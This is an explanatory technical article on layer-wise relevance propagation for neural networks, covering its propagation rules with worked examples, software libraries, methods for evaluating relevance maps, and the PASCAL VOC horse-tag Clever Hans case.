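# Applications of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Vision, Language, Recommendation and Anomaly Detection

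## What layer-wise relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It starts from that output, such as the score for "rooster" on a photograph, and works back through the layers, dividing the number until every pixel has a share. These shares, called relevance, can be positive or negative, and they form a relevance map when shown as colours over the photograph. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) lists uses on text documents, faces and recordings of brain activity. Researchers have since applied LRP to language models, product recommendation and anomaly detection.

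### From a neuron to a relevance map

A neural network consists of successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight learned in training, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In many image networks, the neuron then replaces a negative total with zero, a step called the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the neuron's activation. The final layer of a classifier has one neuron per possible answer. Its raw outputs are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one.

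In a single-layer network, a logit is a sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and each input's share is its own term. A deep network's logit is not a sum of this form over the inputs, but each neuron computes such a sum before its ReLU, so LRP applies the single-layer method to one neuron at a time. The network first processes the input as usual while the software stores the activations. The user then picks the explained score, usually a logit, from which the propagation starts. The output neuron that produced this score begins with all the relevance and divides it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Each of those neurons adds up the relevance it receives from above and divides the total in the same way, and this repeats until the relevance reaches the inputs.

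Write xⱼ for the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ for the weight from j to a neuron k one layer up, zⱼₖ = xⱼwⱼₖ for the contribution of j to k, and zₖ for the total at k, bias included. In the simplest propagation rule, LRP-0, a neuron k with relevance Rₖ sends to j the amount

Rⱼ←ₖ = (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

and the relevance of j is the sum of these amounts over all k. The fractions at k add up to one if the bias has its fraction too, so every layer, its biases counted in, accounts for the same total, namely the explained score. This property is conservation. It is cheap to check and worth checking, because a wrong sum points to a mistake in the code or to one of the leaks described below. A correct sum is much weaker evidence than it looks.

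### A network small enough to do by hand

A small example network has two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3 and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1. It has no biases, and its output is 2h₁ − h₂ = 5.

The output of 5 is the sum of 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so LRP-0 assigns those values to the two hidden neurons as their relevances. At h₁, x₁ contributed two thirds of the total and x₂ one third, so they receive 4 and 2. At h₂, x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed −1, for a total of 1. Multiplying these shares by the relevance of −1 gives −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. The share of x₂ is positive here because x₂ reduces the activation of a neuron that itself reduces the output. In total, x₁ receives 4 − 2 = 2 and x₂ receives 2 + 1 = 3, which add up to the output of 5.

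A shorter calculation gives the same figures. While both hidden neurons are active, the output is 2(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂. Its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, is (1, 3), and multiplying each entry by its input gives (2, 3). LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient times input in any plain ReLU network. To see why, suppose that in some layer the relevance of every neuron k equals its activation times gₖ, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. For an active ReLU neuron the activation is zₖ, so neuron j in the layer below receives the sum over k of (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · zₖgₖ. The totals zₖ cancel, leaving xⱼ times the sum of wⱼₖgₖ, which is xⱼ times the gradient at j. The relation holds at the output, so it holds in every layer below. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove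 it for networks of ReLU and max-pooling neurons (a max-pooling neuron passes on the largest of its inputs). They also report that it fails on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network whose hidden values can be positive or negative.

Sensitivity analysis uses the gradient, or its absolute value or square, to measure how the score would change if an input changed, whereas LRP divides the actual score among the inputs as they are. If x₁ rises from 2 to 4, the gradient stays at (1, 3), but the output rises to 7 and LRP-0 now gives (4, 3), so x₁ has the larger relevance. In their 2016 summary, Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity was large on the empty street, where motorbike-like shapes would have raised the score, while the relevance lay on the scooter.

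### Four rules, and why one network needs several

LRP-0 is one of four main rules. The placements in the table follow *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter by Samek, Arras and colleagues, including members of the original team. A superscript plus keeps only the positive part of a number, and a superscript minus keeps only the negative part. The sums run over everything that feeds into neuron k.

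| Rule | What neuron k sends to j | Result in the example | Usual place in an image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ | (2, 3) | the very top layers |
| LRP-epsilon | zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε) · Rₖ | (1.67, 1.67) for ε = 1 | fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions |
| LRP-gamma | xⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ xᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) · Rₖ | (3.03, 1.97) for γ = 1 | lower convolutional layers |
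| LRP-alpha-beta | (α zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺ − β zⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1 | (3.33, 1.67) for α = 1, β = 0 | lower convolutional layers |

LRP-gamma gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1, every positive weight counts double, so the contributions at the output become 12 and −1, and the hidden relevances become 5.45 and −0.45. The negative relevance of the inhibiting neuron h₂ shrinks by about half, and x₁ now receives more relevance than x₂. LRP-alpha-beta treats positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 1 and β = 0 (called the "z⁺ rule" in some papers, and the limit of LRP-gamma as γ grows), h₂ receives no relevance, and h₁ receives all 5 and divides it two to one between the inputs.

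The three settings all conserve the score exactly but differ on which input matters more. The leave-one-out score, the change in the output when a single input is removed, is the same for both inputs, since setting either to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2. Gibaru and Nyiri show more generally that LRP-0 and the alpha-beta family each solve the same optimization problem, with conservation as the constraint, and differ only in the reference the user supplies. They note that their theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model relies on.

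The main drawback of using LRP-0 everywhere is noise. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient changes erratically between neighbouring inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients, and LRP-0 has the same problem. When Gibaru and Nyiri added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, while the maps from the other rules changed by 0.06 to 0.11%. Half of the LRP-0 relevance was negative, with signs alternating from pixel to pixel. In a perturbation test, which alters inputs in order of relevance and measures how the score changes, LRP-0 did barely better than a random map.

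When the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, zₖ is close to zero and the fractions in LRP-0 become very large. LRP-epsilon limits them by adding a small constant with the same sign as zₖ to the denominator, but this loses some relevance. The value of 1 in the table is unrealistically large (Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in the recurrent part of one of their networks), but it makes the loss easy to see, since the relevance of the inputs then adds up to only 3.33.

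Montavon and colleagues gave these choices a theoretical basis in 2017 with deep Taylor decomposition. The method approximates each neuron linearly around a reference point x̃ and assigns neuron j the amount (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ)wⱼₖ · Rₖ/zₖ. A reference at zero yields LRP-0. A reference at δ times the actual activations, with δ = ε/(zₖ + ε), multiplies every share by zₖ/(zₖ + ε), which is exactly LRP-epsilon. The constant ε thus moves the reference closer to the real data, and a suitable reference also gives LRP-gamma. Samek and colleagues attribute the cleaner maps that both rules produce to this closeness. This is a reasonable explanation of the noise, but it does not show that the cleaner maps are more accurate.

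In the lower convolutional layers, it is hard to separate the positive and negative effects of a single pixel, so a rule that favours positive contributions and credits groups of pixels together works better than LRP-0. The first layer needs a different rule because pixel values can be negative, while LRP-gamma and LRP-alpha-beta assume non-negative inputs. In max-pooling layers, all relevance goes to the largest input. People usually merge batch normalization into the neighbouring layer before applying LRP. Attention layers in transformers and the distances inside many anomaly detectors also need their own rules.

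The propagation rule and its parameters can vary. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, since that leaves nothing to tune. But they find this setting not selective enough on ordinary image classifiers, and report good results with LRP-epsilon on a convolutional text classifier. The 2016 summary preferred α = 2 and β = 1, partly for its "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", a reason that concerns the look of the images rather than the model.

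That older setting has a further catch. The alpha-beta formula assumes that every neuron has both positive and negative contributions, and h₁ in the example has only positive ones. With α = 2 and β = 1 the output sends 10 to h₁ and −5 to h₂. The second term of the formula is undefined at h₁, so common implementations drop it, and h₁ then passes on 20 although it received 10. The inputs end up with (3.33, 11.67), a total of 15 for a score of 5. Gibaru and Nyiri repair this by letting such a neuron divide exactly what it received, which here gives (−3.33, 8.33) and restores the 5. (They write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so that their β = −1 is β = 1 in the table.)

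### Which number to explain

Layer-wise relevance propagation usually starts from the logit of the predicted class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among inputs, uses the logit as the quantity to explain for any classifier with several classes. If the network misclassifies an input, it often helps to start from the logit of the correct class instead, to see what evidence the network had for that class.

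However, a single logit has no fixed meaning, because adding 10 to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The choice between two answers depends on the difference between their logits, and explaining that difference is called contrastive attribution. Suppose the example has a second output, h₁ + h₂ = 4, for a rival class. LRP-0 divides this score into (4, 0). The difference between the two logits is 1, and its relevance is (2, 3) − (4, 0) = (−2, 3). So x₁ supports the first class when that class is explained alone, but counts against it when the two classes are compared.

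Subtracting the two maps is equivalent to starting the propagation at both output neurons, with a minus sign at the rival. One can also merge the two neurons into one, h₁ − 2h₂, and start there. Both procedures give the same result under LRP-0. Under LRP-alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0, subtracting gives (0.33, 0.67) and merging gives (0.67, 0.33), because merging changes which weights are positive. Researchers who report a contrastive map should state which procedure they used.

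The effect of choosing a different class to explain also depends on the propagation rule. Gibaru and Nyiri compared VGG-16's maps for the most probable class and the runner-up on 50 photographs. With α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer, the two maps ranked the pixels almost identically (a rank correlation of 1.00, against 0.76 for LRP-0), so they are of little use for explaining why the network chose one class over the other.

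Probabilities are awkward scores to explain. In the two-class example, the probability of the first class is about 0.73. Its gradient equals the gradient of the logit difference times p(1 − p), about 0.20, so gradient times input gives (−0.39, 0.59). This is a smaller version of the contrastive map, and it no longer sums to the score. The factor approaches zero as the network's confidence grows and p approaches 1, so the map fades for the most confident predictions. Starting propagation at the output neuron with the probability instead of the logit only rescales the logit's map.

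### Negative relevance, biases and access

Negative relevance marks evidence against the explained score. Samek and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates city scenes from everything else, where buildings and cars would get positive relevance and trees negative relevance. Relevance near zero means either that the input contributed little or that its effects along different paths cancelled. With α = 1 and β = 0, a positive score can only produce positive relevance, so the map has no negative regions whatever the image contains. Many published heatmaps show absolute values, which removes the distinction between positive and negative relevance.

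Biases also receive relevance. If the output in the example had a bias of 1, the score would be 6, the inputs would still get (2, 3) under LRP-0, and the remaining 1 would stay with the bias. In a deep network, the biases can receive more relevance than the inputs. Over 200 photographs, Gibaru and Nyiri found that LRP-0 left on average 92% of VGG-16's logit with the biases, compared with 16% for α = 1 and β = 0. Conservation held almost exactly in both cases once they counted the biases. A pixel map can therefore sum to a small fraction of the score even when the code is correct, but its values are then a poor guide to how much of the score the pixels account for.

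LRP requires the model's weights and activations, so it can't explain a system that is only accessible through a web interface. Methods that only query the model can still be used there. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the system's outputs on many altered inputs. LRP needs no such sampling and takes about as much computation as one backward pass, which training performs at every step. Samek and colleagues mention speeds of hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor.

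### Software

Writing the backward pass by hand is tedious and error-prone, so most people use a library. The best overview of these libraries is *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), though it is not neutral, because it also presents its authors' own tool, DynamicLRP. Lee and Millan Arias call Zennit, a PyTorch library, the most flexible and current of the established options. Zennit attaches rules to a network's modules, such as linear or convolutional layers, and lets users assign different rules to different layers. Lee and Millan Arias also repeat the judgment of Zennit's developers that Captum and iNNvestigate, which offer LRP too, are hard to customize. LXT builds on Zennit to support transformers. It needs a patched copy of each supported model, and at the time of the paper it covered Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers.

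DynamicLRP, which appeared in December 2025, attaches rules to elementary operations instead of modules. PyTorch records every addition, multiplication and reshaping in a computation graph so that it can calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP goes backward through that graph, applying a relevance rule for each kind of operation. The graph keeps only the values that gradients require. For a sum c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch does not store a and b, but DynamicLRP needs them to calculate how to divide the relevance of c. It therefore creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues through the graph until it reaches an operation with stored values. It then recomputes a and b from those values and completes the division.

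DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 architectures, including speech models and the state-space model Mamba, without architecture-specific code. A covered operation has a rule, but that rule may not be the right one, so the choice of rule still matters. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance of a sum among its terms in proportion to their absolute size. For the 6 and −1 at the output of the small example, this would give the two hidden neurons 4.29 and 0.71, where LRP-0 gives 6 and −1. For their vision transformer, they also tuned the rules to imitate those of AttnLRP, the method behind LXT, with γ = 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear ones.

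The tuned version matched AttnLRP in a perturbation test (both scored 1.46) and ran faster, at 9.7 iterations per second against 6.0, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.96. On VGG-16 it scored slightly higher than Zennit, 1.77 to 1.69, but ran slower and used more memory. Lee and Millan Arias worked with models of up to about a billion parameters on consumer hardware. They argue that the approach would work in any framework that computes gradients automatically, though they have built it only for PyTorch.

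## How to test a relevance map

Neither conservation nor a map's appearance shows which of several conflicting maps a user should believe. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. A map that highlights the whole digit looks sensible, but it leaves out the missing stroke on the left that helps distinguish a 3 from an 8. The network may also rely on the background, in which case a map that highlights only the object is wrong. A test therefore has to compare the map with the network's behaviour or with an answer known in advance.

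### Removing inputs in order of relevance

Most users start with a perturbation test, since it needs no labels or masks. In the version that Samek and colleagues introduced for colour images, the software divides the image into small squares and ranks them by relevance. It overwrites the top-ranked square with random pixel values, records the explained score, overwrites the next square, and so on. If the map has located what the network uses, the score should fall quickly. The summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

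AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩, with k running from 0 to L

Here f is the score being explained, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image with its k most relevant squares overwritten, and L is the number of steps. The angle brackets denote the average over all images. If a score of 10 falls to 4 and then to 2, the area is (0 + 6 + 8)/3 = 4.67. If it falls to 8 first and then to 2, the area is (0 + 2 + 8)/3 = 3.33.

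Samek and colleagues ran this test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, ILSVRC2012 (objects), SUN397 and MIT Places (both scenes), using two existing networks unchanged. Each step replaced a square of 9 by 9 pixels, and 100 steps replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the random replacement ten times and included a random order of squares as a baseline. They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, an older method that sends the output back through the network's filters and discards negative values on the way.

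LRP had the largest area on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. LRP-epsilon did slightly better than LRP-alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1. Samek and colleagues published the areas as curves, so we can rank the methods but not give the margins between them. Sensitivity analysis did worse than the random order on SUN397 but started out clearly better than random on MIT Places. Both tests used the same network, which was trained on MIT Places images.

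They also compared the file sizes of the maps, reasoning that a good map should be simple. Saved as JPEG files, the SUN397 maps averaged 14 kilobytes for LRP, 20 for deconvolution and 25 for sensitivity analysis. This criterion is weak because a method that drew one dot in the middle of every image would beat all three.

The 2017 journal version, Samek and colleagues' *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned*, repeats the test with squares from 1 by 1 to 19 by 19 pixels. LRP-epsilon did best at every size. Deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis for second place only at 9 by 9 and 19 by 19. The paper's explanation is that the networks' filters are 11 pixels wide, so a large square wipes out a whole filter response while a small one barely affects it. The value of ε also mattered. A value of 100 did much better than 0.01, and 1 did better than much larger or much smaller values.

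The test uses only the order of the relevance values, so it doesn't measure their sizes or signs. It can also give the same score to maps that rank the inputs differently. In the small network from the background section, with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 and an output of 5, LRP-0 ranks x₂ first and LRP-gamma ranks x₁ first. Whichever input is removed first, the output falls from 5 to 2 and then to 0, so both maps get an average drop of (0 + 3 + 5)/3 = 2.67.

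The area also depends on the network. Samek and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that the area rose with the classifier's accuracy during training. Comparing areas makes sense only when the network, the squares and the replacement are the same. A random order gives the lower reference point. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, suggest finding an upper one with a brute-force search for the order that lowers the score fastest.

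The main weakness of perturbation tests is that an image with noisy squares is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the network has lost evidence or because the noise itself disrupts it, and the curve looks the same either way. Samek and colleagues chose uniform noise deliberately, saying in the journal version that it treats all regions equally and shows how the classifier behaves away from real data. But users usually want to know how it behaves on real data, and Arras and colleagues warn that network outputs on noisy images can be unreliable.

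Other fields have their own forms of the problem. Deleting a word can leave a sentence that nobody would write. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) say in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that a blank or single-coloured patch in a microscope image of tissue looks like no tissue at all and distorts the result. In weather models, physical laws tie the inputs together, so changing one alone produces an impossible atmosphere. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* altering physically coherent groups of variables together. A simple precaution for images is to run the test twice, once with noise and once with blurring, and to distrust any ranking that changes.

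The Remove and Retrain procedure tests relevance maps by retraining, which takes more computation. Researchers replace the most relevant pixels of every training image with an average colour, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy drops. This training makes the altered images familiar to the new network, but that network did not produce the maps, and it can learn to use evidence that the original did not use. Arras and colleagues report that the study that proposed the procedure found several gradient-based methods no better than random, including two that did well in Arras and colleagues' own tests.

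### Removing one input at a time

Leave-one-out scores seem a natural standard for a relevance map because they directly measure how the output changes when each input is removed. In the small network, whose output is 2h₁ − h₂, removing x₁ leaves the hidden neurons at 1 and 0, and removing x₂ leaves them both at 2. The output falls from 5 to 2 in both cases, so each input scores 3.

None of the LRP rules gives (3, 3). A rule that conserves the score couldn't, because the two scores add up to 6 and the output is 5.

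The mismatch with LRP-0 comes from a ReLU that switches off. With both hidden neurons active, the output equals x₁ + 3x₂, which gives the shares of 2 and 3. Removing x₂ keeps both neurons active, so the formula still holds and the output falls by exactly 3. Removing x₁ would take h₂ to −1, but the ReLU sets it to 0, so the network returns 2 instead of the 3 given by the formula. LRP-0 describes the network with its currently active neurons, but removing an input can change which neurons are active.

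The sum is 1 too high because the inputs interact. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 when x₂ is present, but only by 2 when x₂ is already gone. Shapley values, which come from game theory and underlie the popular SHAP method, average over both cases. They give each input 2.5, which adds up to 5. Computing them exactly takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

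When inputs interact strongly, their leave-one-out scores can add up to more than the output. Samek and colleagues, in their chapter on explaining network decisions, mention the function f(x, y) = x · y, in which the inputs matter only jointly near the origin. With both inputs at 2, the output is 4, and removing either one reduces it to 0. Each input therefore scores 4, and the scores add up to 8. When inputs are redundant, the scores can add up to less than the output. If the output is the larger of two inputs and both equal 1, removing either changes nothing, so both score 0 even though the output of 1 came from them.

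A relevance map that disagrees with leave-one-out scores is not necessarily wrong. The scores are a poor standard for long texts and photographs because these are full of redundancy. They are more informative when inputs act almost independently. Researchers also use them to judge LRP in transformers.

### Tests with a known answer

If researchers build the task themselves, they can know in advance where the evidence lies. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, consists of 10,000 computer-generated images of simple solids on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". Each image contains 3 to 10 objects, and the software that draws them also records which pixels belong to which object. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object each and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing, counting or locating objects. The test leaves the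 images unaltered, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

Arras and colleagues used two measures. Mass accuracy is the relevance inside the target object divided by the relevance in the whole image. Rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. They applied these to explanations of a Relation Network, which answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives average results for those correctly answered questions.

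| Method | Mass on the target | Rank accuracy on the target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 in hidden layers, special rule for pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

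Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation uses gradients but discards negative signals during the backward pass, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. LRP's special rule for pixels accounts for their fixed minimum and maximum values. On the complex questions, LRP still put 0.82 of its relevance on the objects each question singles out.

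The choice of rule had a larger effect than the choice between LRP and some other methods. Using LRP-epsilon in every layer gave very poor results. Using it in all fully connected layers was consistently worse than using α = 1 and β = 0 throughout the network, and using it in only the last three layers gave equal or slightly lower accuracy. This is nearly the opposite of the perturbation results, where LRP-epsilon performed best. It also goes against the usual advice to mix rules, which comes from ordinary image classifiers. Merging batch normalization into neighbouring layers did not improve accuracy here either.

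The figures in the table are best cases, because Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark itself, which nobody can do on a real task without masks. Integrated Gradients, for instance, dropped to 0.27 with a black reference image. The team also tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels into one positive number per pixel, and the best ones for mass accuracy squared the relevance. Squaring favours concentrated maps: if an object has a relevance of 3 and the background 1, it raises the object's share from 75% to 90%. The 0.85 for LRP is therefore not the share of the logit that LRP assigned to the target. Because every pixel's value is made positive, the benchmark also doesn't test the sign of the relevance.

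The test also assumes that the network based its answer on the object in question. Arras and colleagues checked this by repeating the test with questions about colour, which only the object itself can answer, and LRP's mass accuracy hardly changed (0.87). The assumption is less certain for other questions, because shadows can reveal an object's shape and the masks leave them out. Samek helped to develop LRP and is an author of both this benchmark and the perturbation study. Masks of known defects serve a similar purpose in anomaly detection.

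Higgs and colleagues built a test for networks that predict numbers instead of classes. They trained a network with three hidden layers on Lorenz-63, a set of three equations from 1963 used as a simple model of chaotic weather. The network forecast the three variables a short time ahead almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). The researchers used the known equations to calculate how strongly each variable truly affects the forecast, then multiplied this by the variable's value. The product is the reference for LRP and gradient times input. Sensitivity analysis and methods with an explicit baseline each have their own reference.

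They checked whether maps and references agreed on the signs, the most important variable and the order of the variables, and whether the sizes were correlated. Except for LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, methods agreed well with their own reference, with sign agreement of 0.90 to 1.00 and size correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Maps from LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 also had a correlation of only 0.68 with those from gradient times input, against 0.95 for LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma, even though Higgs and colleagues used the setting in just one layer. This rule discards the contributions that lower a forecast value, which matter as much as those that raise it.

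The rule that did best on CLEVR-XAI did worst on Lorenz-63. These results are compatible because CLEVR-XAI scores where a map places relevance, regardless of sign, while Lorenz-63 tests signed amounts. Users should therefore not expect the same rule to show both which parts of an image a network used and what pushed a forecast up or down.

The Lorenz-63 test has two limits. First, its reference for LRP has the form of gradient times input. LRP-0 is equivalent to gradient times input in such a network, so rules close to LRP-0 have an advantage. Second, the reference comes from physics rather than from the network, so a perfectly faithful map will disagree with it if the network has learned the wrong relationships. Higgs and colleagues found signs of this. For most methods, disagreement was greatest in the calm regions of the system, where forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there,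 so a network can forecast well without having learned the true dynamics.

Robustness tests penalize a method when small changes in the input produce large changes in the map. The chaotic system also casts doubt on these tests, because the correct explanation may itself change abruptly near a tipping point.

### Randomizing the weights

A relevance map should depend on what the network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this, which Arras and colleagues summarize. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels. If the map stays much the same, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation failed, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

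None of these is an LRP rule, but in 2020 Sixt and colleagues extended the criticism to LRP. They argued that several methods that modify the backward pass, including LRP, produce maps that don't depend on the later layers. The argument applies to rules that use only positive contributions. With α = 1 and β = 0, each neuron divides its relevance into positive fractions that add up to one, so every layer averages the pattern it receives from above. In the small network, h₁ always divides its relevance two to one between x₁ and x₂, and h₂ sends everything to x₁. x₁ therefore gets between two thirds and all of the relevance for any output weights, as long as at least one is positive. LRP-0 has no such limit. It gives (2, 3) for output weights of 2 and −1, and (4, 0) for weights of 1 and 1.

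Each additional layer averages again and narrows the range further. In the limit, the later layers affect only the total relevance, not its pattern, because the product of the layers' division tables approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all proportional. The same argument applies to LRP-gamma as γ grows. It does not apply to LRP-0, LRP-epsilon, or LRP-alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1, because their fractions can be negative. Mixing rules also helps keep the later layers' influence on the pattern. With LRP-0 at the output of the small network and α = 1, β = 0 below it, output weights of 2 and −1 give input relevances of (3, 2), while weights of 1 and −2 give (0, 1), so the later layer again determines which input ranks first.

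The evidence on real networks is mixed. Gibaru and Nyiri got nearly identical maps for two classes on VGG-16 with α = 1 and β = 0, which supports Sixt and colleagues. Arras and colleagues reply that we should expect similar maps because an image classifier detects the same features whatever the class. This can explain only part of the similarity, since LRP-0 gave clearly different maps on the same network.

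The results of Arras and colleagues are a better reply to the objection that these maps don't depend on later layers. In the Relation Network, the question joins the image only after the convolutional layers, so such a map could not single out the object the question refers to. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 did so reliably in a 12-layer network, though Arras and colleagues allow that the effect may dominate in much deeper ones. Their results may also differ from what the objection predicts because a convolution covers only a small neighbourhood, so the position of the relevance can survive the averaging while the finer pattern within an object is lost. CLEVR-XAI would detect only whether the position survives. On present evidence, maps from this rule can show which object mattered but are a poor guide to which of its features decided between two classes.

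Binder and colleagues replied in 2023 that the randomization test is itself flawed. A program that drew fresh noise for every network would pass perfectly, because its maps would always differ. And if a researcher randomizes only the later layers, the activations below them stay the same. In the small network, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1 whatever the output weights, so h₁ will tend to contribute more before and after randomization. Even an accurate map should then change only partly. Arras and colleagues add that the test uses an altered network, so it is a poor measure of a map's quality for a real prediction. In their benchmark the order was reversed, with Guided Backpropagation doing fairly well and Grad-CAM coming last.

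Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method. If a method fails, that is a reason to look further, and the quickest way is to compare its maps for two classes on the same image.

### What to report

Readers can tell almost none of the choices behind a relevance map from the picture alone, so Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist. They trace the differences between methods to five choices: what counts as an absent input, what the prediction is compared with, which path the comparison follows, which range of altered inputs is considered, and which quantity is passed through the network. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement between two methods is therefore normal and doesn't show which one is wrong.

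In LRP, the rules and the explained score determine what passes through the network. A study should name the rule for each group of layers, including the input layer, and give the values of ε, γ, α and β. It should say whether the score is a logit, a difference of logits or something else, and for which class. It should also name the software, because libraries differ in how they treat biases, batch normalization and neurons with only positive contributions, and say whether the map shows absolute or squared relevance values.

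A paper should describe its test as carefully as its map. For a perturbation test, it should give the size of the regions, what replaced them, the number of steps and images, and the result of perturbing regions in random order. A comparison with other methods should also give their settings and state whether LRP was tuned on the data used to evaluate it.

Innani and colleagues, who surveyed more than 100 studies in computational pathology, recommend checking that explanations stay stable across scanners and tissue stains, which can change an image without changing the diagnosis. They also separate two questions that studies often conflate: whether the highlighted region influences the prediction, and whether the explanation helps a pathologist reach a useful clinical understanding. Perturbation tests address the first question, but only experts can judge the second. A map that highlights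 the edge of a slide gives a pathologist little clinical understanding, but it may accurately describe a network that has learned to rely on slide edges.

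## Explaining single decisions of image classifiers

A user can form a hypothesis about a model from the relevance map of a single photograph, then test it by editing the photograph. The best-known example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 classes such as horse, boat and sofa. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) used LRP to compare two classifiers on its test images. One was a deep convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then adapted to PASCAL VOC. The other was a Fisher-vector classifier, a type that was among the best before deep networks overtook it.

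A Fisher-vector classifier divides the image into small overlapping patches and describes the edges in each one. It compares these descriptions with typical patches from the training images, averages the results into one long vector, and uses that vector to score each class. LRP can run backwards through these steps even though the model is not a neural network. The researchers divided the score among the vector's entries, used LRP-epsilon to divide each entry's share among the patches, and spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. The last step makes the relevance maps blurry, but they still did better than a random order in a perturbation test.

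### One photograph of a horse

A PASCAL VOC photograph can contain both a horse and a person, so each of the 20 outputs is a separate score for whether one class is present. It therefore makes sense to explain the "horse" score without comparing it with another class.

For the deep network, the team used LRP-alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1 in every layer, which was common at the time. A user today would more likely use different rules at different depths and recompute the map with a second setting to see what changes. The user can also stop the propagation before it reaches the pixels. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) showed on the same two kinds of classifier that the stopping layer affects a map's resolution and meaning.

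In one photograph, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher-vector model's relevance lay in the bottom-left corner, which contained a small source tag with copyright text. This suggested that the Fisher-vector model recognised horses by the tag. If so, removing the tag should lower the "horse" score, and adding it to a picture without a horse should raise the score.

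In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) removed the tag from a horse image, and the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse. They then placed a sports car on a green meadow, which the model correctly did not label as a horse. When they added the tag to this image, the model classified it as a horse.

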